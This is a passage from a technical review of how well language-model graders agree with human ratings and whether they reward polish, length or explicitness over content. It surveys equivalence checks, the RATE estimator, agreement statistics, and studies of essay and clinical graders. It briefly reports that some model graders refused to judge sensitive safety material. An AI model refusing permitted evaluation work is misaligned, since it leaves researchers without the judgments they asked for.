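For Overall Score this is 31.1 / (31.1 + 9.5), or about 77%. That figure is for scores averaged by paper, but the wider spread for separate pairs in the anonymous draft by Amirshahi and colleagues still gives 54%. The scores therefore moved for most of the reviews, so a handful of botched rewrites can't have produced the result.

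### A small change in every pair

A cause present in nearly every pair would fit these numbers well, possibly smoother prose or greater explicitness. The draft suggests that graders treat "improved fluency, organization, or explicitness as evidence of stronger review quality". Fluency is clearly a matter of style here, but explicitness may not be.

Suppose a reviewer writes "Table 3, which seeds?" and the rewrite says "The authors should state which random seeds they used for Table 3." Most people, probably including the students, would call these equivalent. But the second version is easier to act on, and a grader using a constructiveness rubric could reasonably score it higher. If every rewrite made a few such improvements, a rise of five or six points could be partly deserved even with 100% of the pairs judged equivalent on the yes-or-no question.

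The students' ratings are consistent with this. Two of them averaged 4.28, so if they used only 4s and 5s, about 72% of their ratings were 4s. They seem to have noticed small differences in most of the pairs they read. The third student gave almost all 5s, and it isn't clear whether the other two were stricter or saw worse rewrites. The scale also doesn't record whether a difference should raise or lower a content score. A rewrite can get a 4 for spelling out an implied criticism, which should raise the score, or for losing a detail, which should lower it.

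Some evidence suggests that rewriting loses detail. *PeerReveal* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare 1,810 AI-rewritten peer reviews from another dataset with the human originals. The model judged 91.2% of the rewrites faithful, and the unfaithful ones mostly dropped something small, such as a citation or a line-level correction. If the rewrites in the 29-metric experiment had the same fault, a grader that looked only at content would have marked them down, and the true style effect would be larger than 5.573 points. The grader also counted slightly fewer insights after rewriting, which suggests that the rewrites didn't add new criticisms, though they may have stated the old ones more clearly.

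A tiny change repeated in every pair can shift verdicts in a way that may be correct. Wu and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models that decided whether a table or figure supported a claim. When the rewriter made the claims more cautious, for instance by changing "46.6%" to "approximately 46.6%", all 11 became more likely to judge them supported, though accuracy hardly changed for most models. A looser claim is easier to support, so a good verifier should make part of that shift.

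An equivalence check can only show that the content didn't change much. Separating the effect of explicitness from that of polish would require people to score both versions blind, using the grader's rubric. Sampling each rewriting method separately would also help. Each review had six rewrites, so a random sample of 50 pairs includes only about eight from each method, and one method that embellished the reviews could easily go unnoticed.

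### Do people's ratings repeat?

All of this assumes that another group of reviewers would reach roughly the same result. Arvan and Parde (2025) tested this for one study of paraphrasing systems as part of ReproHum, a project that repeats human evaluations in language research to see whether the results hold. In the original study, by Hosking and Lapata, crowdworkers saw a question and two paraphrases from different systems and picked the one that better kept the meaning. The study used 200 questions and collected three judgments for each comparison. Arvan and Parde repeated the task with new workers on a different platform. Both studies included some paraphrases with a completely different meaning to catch inattentive workers.

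Each system's score runs from −100, if it lost every comparison, to 100, if it won every one:

| System | Original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57.00 |
| Separator | −6 | 1.44 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −13.44 |
| DiPS | −39 | −45.00 |

Both sets of scores ranked the systems in the same order, and the correlation between them was 0.99. The project also uses a coefficient of variation, corrected for small samples, for which values up to about 10 count as good reproducibility. Three systems were below that, and DiPS was just above it at 10.31. The researchers added 100 to every score before calculating the coefficient, because it is unreliable when scores are near zero, and the coefficient's size depends on the number added. The raw scores are easier to interpret, and none changed by more than eight points on a 200-point scale.

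Individual judgments were less stable than the averages. The workers in the repeat had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.539, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wu and colleagues' four researchers had a kappa of 0.25. Kappa drops when nearly every answer is the same, and Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was 0.71. Even so, the researchers agreed that few rewrites changed the meaning but disagreed about which ones. An overall failure rate is therefore more trustworthy than a list of failed pairs, so the last step of the protocol removes pairs under more than one rule.

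The reproduction has limits as evidence for equivalence reviews. Its workers chose the better of two paraphrases, and the better one could still have changed the meaning. The texts were single questions, while a peer review can contain a dozen points. Arvan and Parde couldn't compare agreement among the workers with the original study because the original responses weren't available. Publishing every annotation, not only the averages, avoids that problem.

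The original study also found that VAE, the system that kept the meaning best, varied the wording least. A very high pass rate may mean only that the rewrites barely changed anything, so reporting how much the style changed is also useful.

### Language models as checkers

Having people read thousands of pairs is expensive, so many studies use a language model to check for equivalence. The same model may also write the rewrites and grade them. The checks become circular when one model, or several with similar tendencies, does more than one of these jobs. A model that misses a change in meaning while writing is unlikely to catch it while checking. If the checker accepts a more explicit sentence as equivalent and the grader gives it an extra point, the result looks like a style effect, though it may reflect a difference in meaning.

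In Tadimeti and colleagues' study, GPT-5-Chat wrote the reference rewrites and then scored all the rewrites for semantic similarity, including its own, which scored highest at 4.94 out of 5. The researchers reduced the risk of GPT-5-Chat favoring its own rewrites by first adjusting the scoring rubric to match human ratings. But they also trained the small model on GPT-5-Chat's rewrites, so the small model's improvement partly measures how well it learned GPT-5-Chat's way of writing.

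Using models from different companies to write and check the altered answers helps avoid having a model check its own output. For their reliability tests, Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the altered answers and Gemini 3 Pro check them. But when Gemini returned safety errors, GPT-4o mini did the checking too, so it checked its own answers on what was probably the most sensitive material.

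Human reviewers then accepted, edited or rejected the altered answers. They changed nothing on three of the benchmarks. On AgentHarm, they edited 14 of the 16 agent records that were supposed to break the rules, so human review was clearly necessary there. It was less effective on the verbosity test, in which answers are rewritten to be longer "with additional explanation" and treated as equivalent to the originals. A reviewer who checks whether the rewrite followed that instruction will approve it, even though the added explanation may deserve credit under the rubric.

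Models have become better at judging whether two texts mean the same thing. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that an early ChatGPT matched human judgments of whether two texts were paraphrases in 54% of cases, about the rate of random guessing. More recent checkers have done far better on short texts. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged 1,072 pairs of reworded benchmark questions and agreed with an automatic pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* lists the same number of pairs for the same three benchmarks, so the two papers probably share their annotations and don't count as separate evidence. It also reports that keeping a paraphrase only if every model judge accepted it raised agreement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,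 from 92.4% to about 97.7%.

Those figures cover only the pairs the pipeline kept, so they show how often it accepted a bad rewrite but not how many good ones it rejected. If it tends to reject the largest style changes, the experiment will underestimate the style effect.

Checking longer, open-ended texts is harder. In *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), education experts read three comments on the same student essay or lesson and picked the one whose ideas differed most. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced by newer models, did the same task. On the lesson comments, GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice in 70.6% of the cases the experts found easy and 44.1% of those they found hard, where guessing would give 33%. The models still beat every other automatic method in the test, and Nam and colleagues recommend them for triage but not as a replacement for expert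 review. Judging a rewrite of a single text should be easier than comparing comments by different authors, but the hard cases are the ones that matter in a review of rewrites.

Some studies use text embeddings instead of a language model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a program can calculate how similar two texts are. Embeddings are a poor choice for style experiments because they respond to style too. Nam and colleagues tested this on only one pair of comments, rewriting both in a more formal style without changing their content. The similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while those from the two language models changed by 5% or less.

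Embedding scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In *PeerReveal*, the claims in rewritten machine learning reviews had a similarity of 78.4 out of 100 with the originals, but an AI-generated review of the same paper, written without the human one, still scored 62.9. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several checks on reworded grading prompts. The embedding similarity averaged 0.93, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, and three language models gave averages of 79% to 84%. Human annotators, who judged whether two prompts called for the same evaluation task, gave 76 out of 100. The scales aren't interchangeable, but a researcher who had only the embedding score would have been more confident than the annotators were.

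Researchers can measure how often the model checker is wrong by having people check a random sample of rewrites. Suppose a model accepts 3,600 of 4,000 rewrites, and people who haven't seen its verdicts read 200 of the accepted ones and find 10 that changed the meaning. The error rate among accepted rewrites is then about 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9%, and researchers can use the upper figure in the bounding calculation for Overall Score. They should also have people read some of the 400 rejected rewrites to see whether the model discarded good ones. *Hallucination-R1* had at least three graduate students judge each of 500 question pairs to rule out biases that its model checkers might share, and found that the human and model judgments broadly agreed.

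### Rewriting twice

The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (*RATE*), which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed for reward models, can remove some side effects of rewriting without anyone having to find them first.

Suppose we want to know how much a grader rewards a feature, such as length. Let w be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Re(y, w) is a rewrite of answer y that sets the feature to w, and R is the grader's score. The obvious estimate for an answer that already has the feature compares the original with one rewrite:

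R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

The problem is that the rewriting model also fixes typos and tidies the grammar. The original doesn't have those improvements and the rewrite does, so the difference mixes the feature with the tidying. RATE rewrites the rewrite to put the feature back, and compares the two model-written texts:

- for answers with the feature: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- for answers without it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

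The estimate is the average of these differences over all the answers. To see why it works, suppose the feature adds f points to the score, the original's polish adds u and the rewriting model's polish adds v. The single-rewrite estimate is (f + u) − v, which is wrong by u − v. The double-rewrite estimate is (f + v) − v, which is f.

Reber and colleagues give the example of a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typos. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect the score. The original scored −7.6, and a rewrite that no longer started with a vowel scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite started with a vowel again, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it estimates an effect of zero. When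 the researchers added more typos to all the reviews that started with vowels, the error from using a single rewrite grew, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues also used RATE on several leading reward models of the time, which newer ones have since replaced. Comparing the scores of long and short answers gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did. They conclude that the supposed length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method.

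RATE's estimator is exactly right if the rewriting model's side effects are the same, on average, in both directions and add to the score without interacting with the feature. Typo correction probably meets the first condition, since a model fixes spelling in both directions. Changes in content may not, because a model tends to add reasons when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. RATE compares a short version with a re-lengthened one, so the added reasons stay in the estimate and count as an effect of length. Reviewers still need to check those two texts against each other, and the meaning can change in each of the two rounds of rewriting.

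The round trip can also reveal unintended changes. If rewriting changed only the feature, the second rewrite should return the scores to where they started. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of answers from a dialogue dataset and then changed it back, the scores did not return to their starting point, so the rewriting model must have altered something else too.

RATE can't replace the comparison with human originals in the peer-review experiment. Both of the texts it compares come from a language model, so any extra credit for a model's polish cancels out, as it does in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' comparison of confident and hedged papers. Amirshahi and colleagues set out to measure that extra credit. An experiment on polish has to include the human original, so it depends on reviewers who can tell whether the polished version adds any content.

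## How closely graders agree with independent human ratings

Reviewers can compare two versions of an answer to check whether both say the same thing, but the comparison doesn't show what score either one deserves. To find that out, people have to score the answers themselves, using the grader's rubric and without seeing its scores. Most claims that a model can replace human graders rest on how closely its scores match theirs. A close match is good evidence that a grader works in general, but weak evidence that it ignores style.

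### Building a rating study

People rarely rate every answer, because expert time is expensive. A Rwandan project paid clinicians $9.17 for each AI answer they rated. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* estimates that even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

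The measured agreement depends on how researchers sample answers. A random sample estimates agreement on ordinary answers but may contain few very good or very bad ones. Sampling evenly across the range of human scores fixes this, but the wider spread of quality also makes a high correlation easier to reach. To measure the effect of style, researchers also need answers in different styles, ideally from several systems.

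Raters also shouldn't know which system wrote an answer. Removing the system's name isn't always enough, since a rater who has read fifty answers may recognise a system by its headings.

Human raters and model graders should also work from the same rubric and information. When researchers at RAND compared model graders with non-expert raters, they gave both the same rubric and discouraged the people from searching the web, which the models couldn't do.

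Several people should rate each answer, because a single score reflects one person's harshness and lapses in attention. In a fully crossed design, every rater scores every item, so researchers can separate harsh raters from weak answers. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students each score the same 150 items once on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100), with the order of scales and items shuffled.

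Researchers then combine the scores by averaging, by majority vote or by discussion. Discussion catches mistakes, but the final scores are no longer independent of each other, and some raters may have changed theirs because a colleague was persuasive.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the person and the grader give the same verdict. It can be high by luck if one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a grader each mark 100 answers as pass or fail:

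| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Human: fail | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. But a grader that passed 85% of answers at random would agree with this person quite often too. It would match a human pass 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of the time and a human fail 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75% of the time, or 67.5% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the grader covers:

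κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38

If the person and the grader had each passed half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. Kappas from datasets with different pass rates are therefore hard to compare.

For scores on a scale, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when two raters' scores are close. The usual version weights each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

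Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D₀/Dₑ, where D₀ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits studies where each person rates only part of the sample.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. A constant difference between the two sets affects neither correlation. If a person gives five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the grader gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, both correlations are a perfect 1.

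The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, can take that difference into account. For n items and k raters, Li and colleagues use

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1) × MS_E + (k/n) × (MS_R − MS_E))

The MS terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance. MS_I reflects how much the items differ, MS_R reflects how much the raters differ in harshness, and MS_E reflects the remaining variation. In the five-answer example, MS_I is 5, MS_R is 10 and MS_E is 0, so the ICC is 5 / (5 + 0.4 × 10), or 0.56. A related formula gives the reliability of k raters' average score, which is higher than a single rater's reliability because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel.

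Mean absolute error is simpler. It is the average size of the gap between the grader's score and the human score, often divided by the length of the scale.

### Results across many tasks

The broadest comparison uses JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already rated. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on it, all since replaced by newer ones, using the human annotators' instructions where possible. GPT-4o agreed best with the human ratings, with an average kappa of 0.28 on categories and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded scores.

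Agreement varies widely around the averages, as these kappas show. The ceiling is how well one person's verdicts match the combined human verdict, where the dataset has enough individual ratings to calculate it.

| Dataset | What the grader judges | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural pairs | Which answer follows the instruction | 0.84 | 0.72 | Not available |
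| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | The same, with a tempting wrong answer | 0.58 | 0.20 | Not available |
| QAGS | Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat | Qualities of a chat reply | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot's conversation is safe | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

The two LLMBar rows are the most relevant to style. Mixtral looked competent on natural pairs but was only slightly better than chance on adversarial pairs, where the worse answer had superficial appeal. The adversarial pairs may be harder in other ways too, but a developer who validated Mixtral only on natural pairs would have missed this weakness.

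Some of the poor agreement in the safety results reflects refusals. Models sometimes refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced each invalid reply with a random one so that every model had the same number of judgments. People also disagreed with each other on DICES, so no grader could have scored very high.

On graded scores, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, but they call this speculative. If they are right, validating a grader against crowd workers could make a preference for polish look like accuracy. They also warn that, more generally, human raters and graders may agree because they share a bias.

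The models also agreed more with people about human writing than about machine-generated text. Bavaresco and colleagues see this as consistent with a bias towards model-written text. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the datasets of human writing also involve different judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

Li and colleagues show how pooling tasks can make a grader look better than it is. They sampled 25 items from each of six benchmarks and compared their 12 students with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. These are the results on the 0–5 scale. The two reliability columns show how consistent each group's average score is, and the error is a share of the scale:

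| Benchmark | Reliability of the people | Reliability of the models | ICC between people and models | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.102 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgments) | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 0.095 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 0.130 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.100 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 | 0.157 |
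| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 0.085 |
| All six together | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.111 |

The pooled ICC of 0.853 is high, but it doesn't reflect agreement on half of the benchmarks. Li and colleagues call the same pattern in the models' pooled reliability a "reliability illusion". Pooling raises the ICC because it mixes items with very different scores, and the ICC increases with the spread between items. Agreement is weakest on summaries, truthfulness and open-ended answers. These are closer to the long answers that developers usually want graded, and style can matter more in them than in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

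MT-Bench has the lowest ICC but also the smallest error. This can happen when most scores are close together, because a grader that gave every answer the average score would then have a small error even though it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

The grading scale affected agreement less than the task did. Pooled agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10, but on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale gave the highest agreement. With 25 items per benchmark, such differences could easily be noise.

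*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), by the RAND researchers who ran the reliability tests in an earlier section, compared five ways of setting up a grader on four benchmarks with expert scores: student essays, specialised biology questions, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and potentially harmful answers. The simplest method put the task, the rubric and the scale into one prompt. More elaborate ones had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into weighted sub-criteria, check one item at a time, or tune the prompt automatically on synthetic examples.

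The single prompt did best overall. It reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, but those baselines were weak (two small open models trained for grading, and GPT-4.1 nano). The five models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are out of date. In several cases the single prompt matched or beat non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost, but Dev and colleagues had only three non-experts for the essays and three for the biology questions, and they call this comparison a preliminary pilot.

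The expert-scored answers also have limitations. For the harmful answers, three people each gave a 0 or a 1, and the researchers summed these into a score from 0 to 3. A score of 2 therefore means that one of the three disagreed, not that the answer was two-thirds harmful. All 48 biology answers came from one model, Mistral-7B. If a grader added a point to everything written in that model's style, correlations within the set could not reveal it.

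Some narrower studies report strong agreement. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, o3-mini scored clinical summaries using a rubric already validated for human use. Its ICC with human evaluators was 0.818, and the median difference between its scores and theirs was zero.

### Questions the grader can't answer itself

A grader may know less about a subject than the people it replaces. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens in that case and whether giving the grader a reference answer helps.

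Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure". Any mistake made an answer incorrect. The annotators had the reference answer and could look things up, but couldn't use a chatbot.

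Five of the six models then graded the answers. Since these models had also taken the test, the researchers could separate the questions that a grader had answered correctly from those that it had got wrong. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the human verdicts:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Two answers, question it got right | Two answers, question it got wrong | One answer, question it got right | One answer, question it got wrong |
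|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged pairs well only on questions that it could answer itself. Using its own answer as the reference improved its judgments when that answer was right but worsened them when it was wrong. Using the expert's answer largely removed the difference between questions it could answer and those it couldn't.

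The reference seems to help because it is correct, not because a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o got right, the five graders' average kappa was 0.69 when they were given the expert's answer as a reference, 0.61 with a human-verified GPT-4o answer, and 0.46 with no reference. Kappa dropped to 0.21 when the researchers added a mistake to the experts' answers but kept the style. Unverified references are risky, since 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

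These results probably make the graders look slightly better than they are. The annotators and the grader used the same reference, so an oversight in it could lead both to the same wrong verdict. The researchers also removed the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. This makes the remaining verdicts more trustworthy but excludes some of the hardest cases.

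The low kappas on questions the grader couldn't answer are the most relevant figures for style. A grader that can't check an answer has to judge it on something else, plausibly how expert it sounds. The experiment didn't vary the answers' style, so it doesn't show that this happened. It does suggest that a grader's preference for polish may matter most on difficult material, and that a correct reference answer could reduce that bias.

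### Why a good agreement figure can hide a style effect

Suppose people and a grader mark 100 answers, 50 polished and 50 plain. People pass 25 of each. The grader passes the same 25 polished answers plus 5 that people failed. It passes only 20 of the 25 plain answers that people passed, and no other plain answers.

The grader and the human raters agree on 90 of the 100 answers. Both pass half, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80, higher than nearly any result in JUDGE-BENCH. Yet the grader passes 60% of polished answers and 40% of plain ones, while people pass 50% of each. If one system always writes polished answers and another always writes plain ones, the grader's pass rate will be 20 points higher for the first system even though the two are equally good.

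Correlation is even less sensitive. Suppose a grader reproduces the human score exactly, except that it adds half a point to polished answers, which make up half the sample and are no better than the others. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.25, and

r = 1.5 / √(1.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.99

A developer would be delighted with that correlation, but half a point can easily be more than the difference between two competing systems.

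A simple check is to average the grader's score minus the human score separately for each style. In the pass/fail example, this difference is +10 percentage points for polished answers and −10 for plain ones. A grader that is merely harsh would score both groups below the human ratings by the same amount. Few studies have enough human ratings in every style to run this check.

Graders that correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ widely in how harshly they score, as Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders shows. The audit used 977 Portuguese essays and 1,400 English ones, and Sunkavalli registered the analysis plan before collecting any scores. On the Portuguese exam's 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest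 and most lenient graders was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people who scored the same essays differed by about 1%.

Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader lowered the average score by 133 points, while the correlation with human scores barely changed, from .51 to .53. Weighted kappa fell from .36 to .25 because it is sensitive to harshness, but it doesn't show whether the grader became harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

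This harshness matters most when there is a pass mark. With a cut-off of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

The graders were also not always equally harsh on weak and strong essays. On two of the four sets of English essays, they were harsher on better essays, even after Sunkavalli corrected for random error in the human scores. On one set there was no such pattern, and on the other they were harsher on weaker essays. Applying the same correction to every essay would therefore not always work.

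The audit also measured the halo effect, in which a good impression on one sub-score raises the others. Sunkavalli estimated this effect from how strongly a grader's sub-scores moved together after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and the grader's harshness.

In the registered comparison, the models appeared to show at least as much halo as trained people, but the models had scored Portuguese essays and the people had scored English ones. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. He considers the question unresolved.

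In an audit of six cheaper graders, asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the median halo, from .31 to .16. This could help reduce style effects, because presentation can influence the other sub-scores even when the rubric scores it separately. But the audit didn't vary the essays' style, so it doesn't show how much of the halo came from polish.

### Six clinicians and five graders in Rwanda

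One model grader matched the average scores in the Rwandan ratings but did not respond to answer length as the human raters did. The ratings come from *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Community health workers had submitted questions that simulated requests for clinical advice, and the researchers sampled 524 of what they call question-answer pairs. Each question had up to six answers, five from AI systems and one from a local clinician, for roughly 3,000 answers in total.

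Six Rwandan doctors worked in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors separately scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, possible harm and understanding of local context. They then met with the third doctor to discuss any scores more than one point apart. The researchers dropped 18 cases that the doctors couldn't resolve. Some of the human scores were therefore negotiated, and the researchers didn't record how the discussions changed them.

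Five models scored the same answers using the full rubric and four examples of human scores. The researchers counted a grader as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two (the paper's discussion section says one), Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was mostly too lenient, and GPT-5 was mostly too harsh. Newer models have since replaced several of these graders.

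The prompt also told the graders not to let an answer's length or wording influence them. Williams and colleagues estimated how much the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer:

| Rater | Odds ratio for longer answers | Criteria matched, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 3 |
| Doctors | 1.20 | – |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 4 |
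| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 1 |

Claude, which matched the doctors on the most criteria, rewarded length far more than they did. GPT-5 rewarded length exactly as much as the doctors did but was much harsher overall. Both results are possible because the equivalence test compares average scores, and a grader that scores long answers too high and short answers too low can still get the average right. A developer who picked Claude for its agreement with the doctors would have got one of the graders most likely to favour a wordy system.

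Williams and colleagues suggest that a preference for comprehensive answers could explain the extra credit for length. But every grader except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content, which should lose padded answers points, and these graders weren't as lenient about missing information. Doctors also favoured answers written by other clinicians. If those answers were shorter, this would have made the doctors' preference for longer answers look weaker than it was.

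Combining graders into a weighted jury raised the number of matched criteria from four to five. The researchers chose the weights to fit the same doctors' scores, so the improvement may not carry over to new answers. A jury with equal weights matched the doctors on only one criterion. No grader or jury matched them on demographic bias, because the models gave nearly every answer a perfect score while the doctors sometimes saw a problem.

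The rubric may explain some of the poor agreement. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's HealthBench, which reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 of its criteria. HealthBench's grader only decides, yes or no, whether an answer meets specific requirements, such as giving the right dose. A score from 1 to 5 on a general criterion depends much more on the grader's impression.

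### When more than one rating is defensible

Every statistic so far uses the human score as the correct answer, but some responses don't have a single correct score. A sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, so a careful rater could accept either label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, which differs from ordinary disagreement because one person can consider several ratings correct.

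Most rating studies make people choose one label even when more than one could reasonably apply, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced-choice elicitation. With a response set, the rater instead selects every label that could reasonably apply. For a yes/no question about toxicity, the possible sets are "yes", "no" and "both".

If y is the share of raters who would select only "yes", b is the share who would select both, and f is the probability that someone in the second group picks "yes" when forced to choose, then

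share of forced "yes" ratings = y + b × f

Suppose 35% of people think a comment is clearly toxic, 35% think it clearly isn't, and 30% think either label is defensible. Suppose also that a grader, sampled many times, gives these three judgments in the same proportions. If people in the middle group choose "toxic" 20% of the time, the human total is 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 41%, and the majority label is "not toxic". If the grader chooses "toxic" 80% of the time in those cases, its total is 59% and its label is "toxic". The study records a disagreement, although people and the grader differ only in which label they choose when they think either is defensible.

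A 50–50 split might mean that raters firmly disagree, or that every rater finds both labels reasonable and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets (the labels each rater finds reasonable) only if the task has an option for every possible set. The toxicity question would meet this condition if it had a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it when both labels are reasonable.

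Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when they compared forced choices. When they used response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with people was 30% worse. The 30% figure assumes that response sets are the correct standard. Guerdan and colleagues argue for that standard on practical grounds, because it lets the grader's user decide how to treat borderline cases. A content moderator might remove anything that could reasonably be called toxic, while a researcher might leave borderline cases out of the analysis.

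Their framework isn't about style, but style could affect the tie-breaking probability f, as it can when a pairwise prompt forbids ties. Studies that drop disputed items or settle them by negotiation, as the finance and Rwandan studies did, lose some of the evidence about whether this happens. Forced-choice studies keep the items but can't distinguish a grader that breaks ties by style from one that misreads the rubric. With response sets, researchers could check whether a grader's choices follow style on items where people accept both labels, though they would need many such items and raters who don't select "both" just to avoid deciding.

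## Whether human raters are swayed by style too

Human ratings can expose a grader's style bias only if the human raters don't share it. If both give extra credit for length, fluency or confidence, their scores will agree and the grader will look accurate. Evidence on how much people do this comes from an experiment with deliberately flawed answers, millions of public votes on chatbots, and a study of professors judging answers in their own field.

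### Answers with planted flaws

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general-knowledge questions. (Macharla Vasu and colleagues' paper on conference submissions is a separate study with almost the same title.) Each question got one correct answer, three with factual errors of increasing severity, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar, all in versions of about 100 words and about 50. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 had not included the intended flaw.

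On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers compared every pair of types on every question, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged the pairs, and twenty experts judged a sample of 200. The experts were people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they read carefully but had no special knowledge of the topics.

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The expected score of answer A against answer B is

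1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Half of the 12 types show the main differences:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
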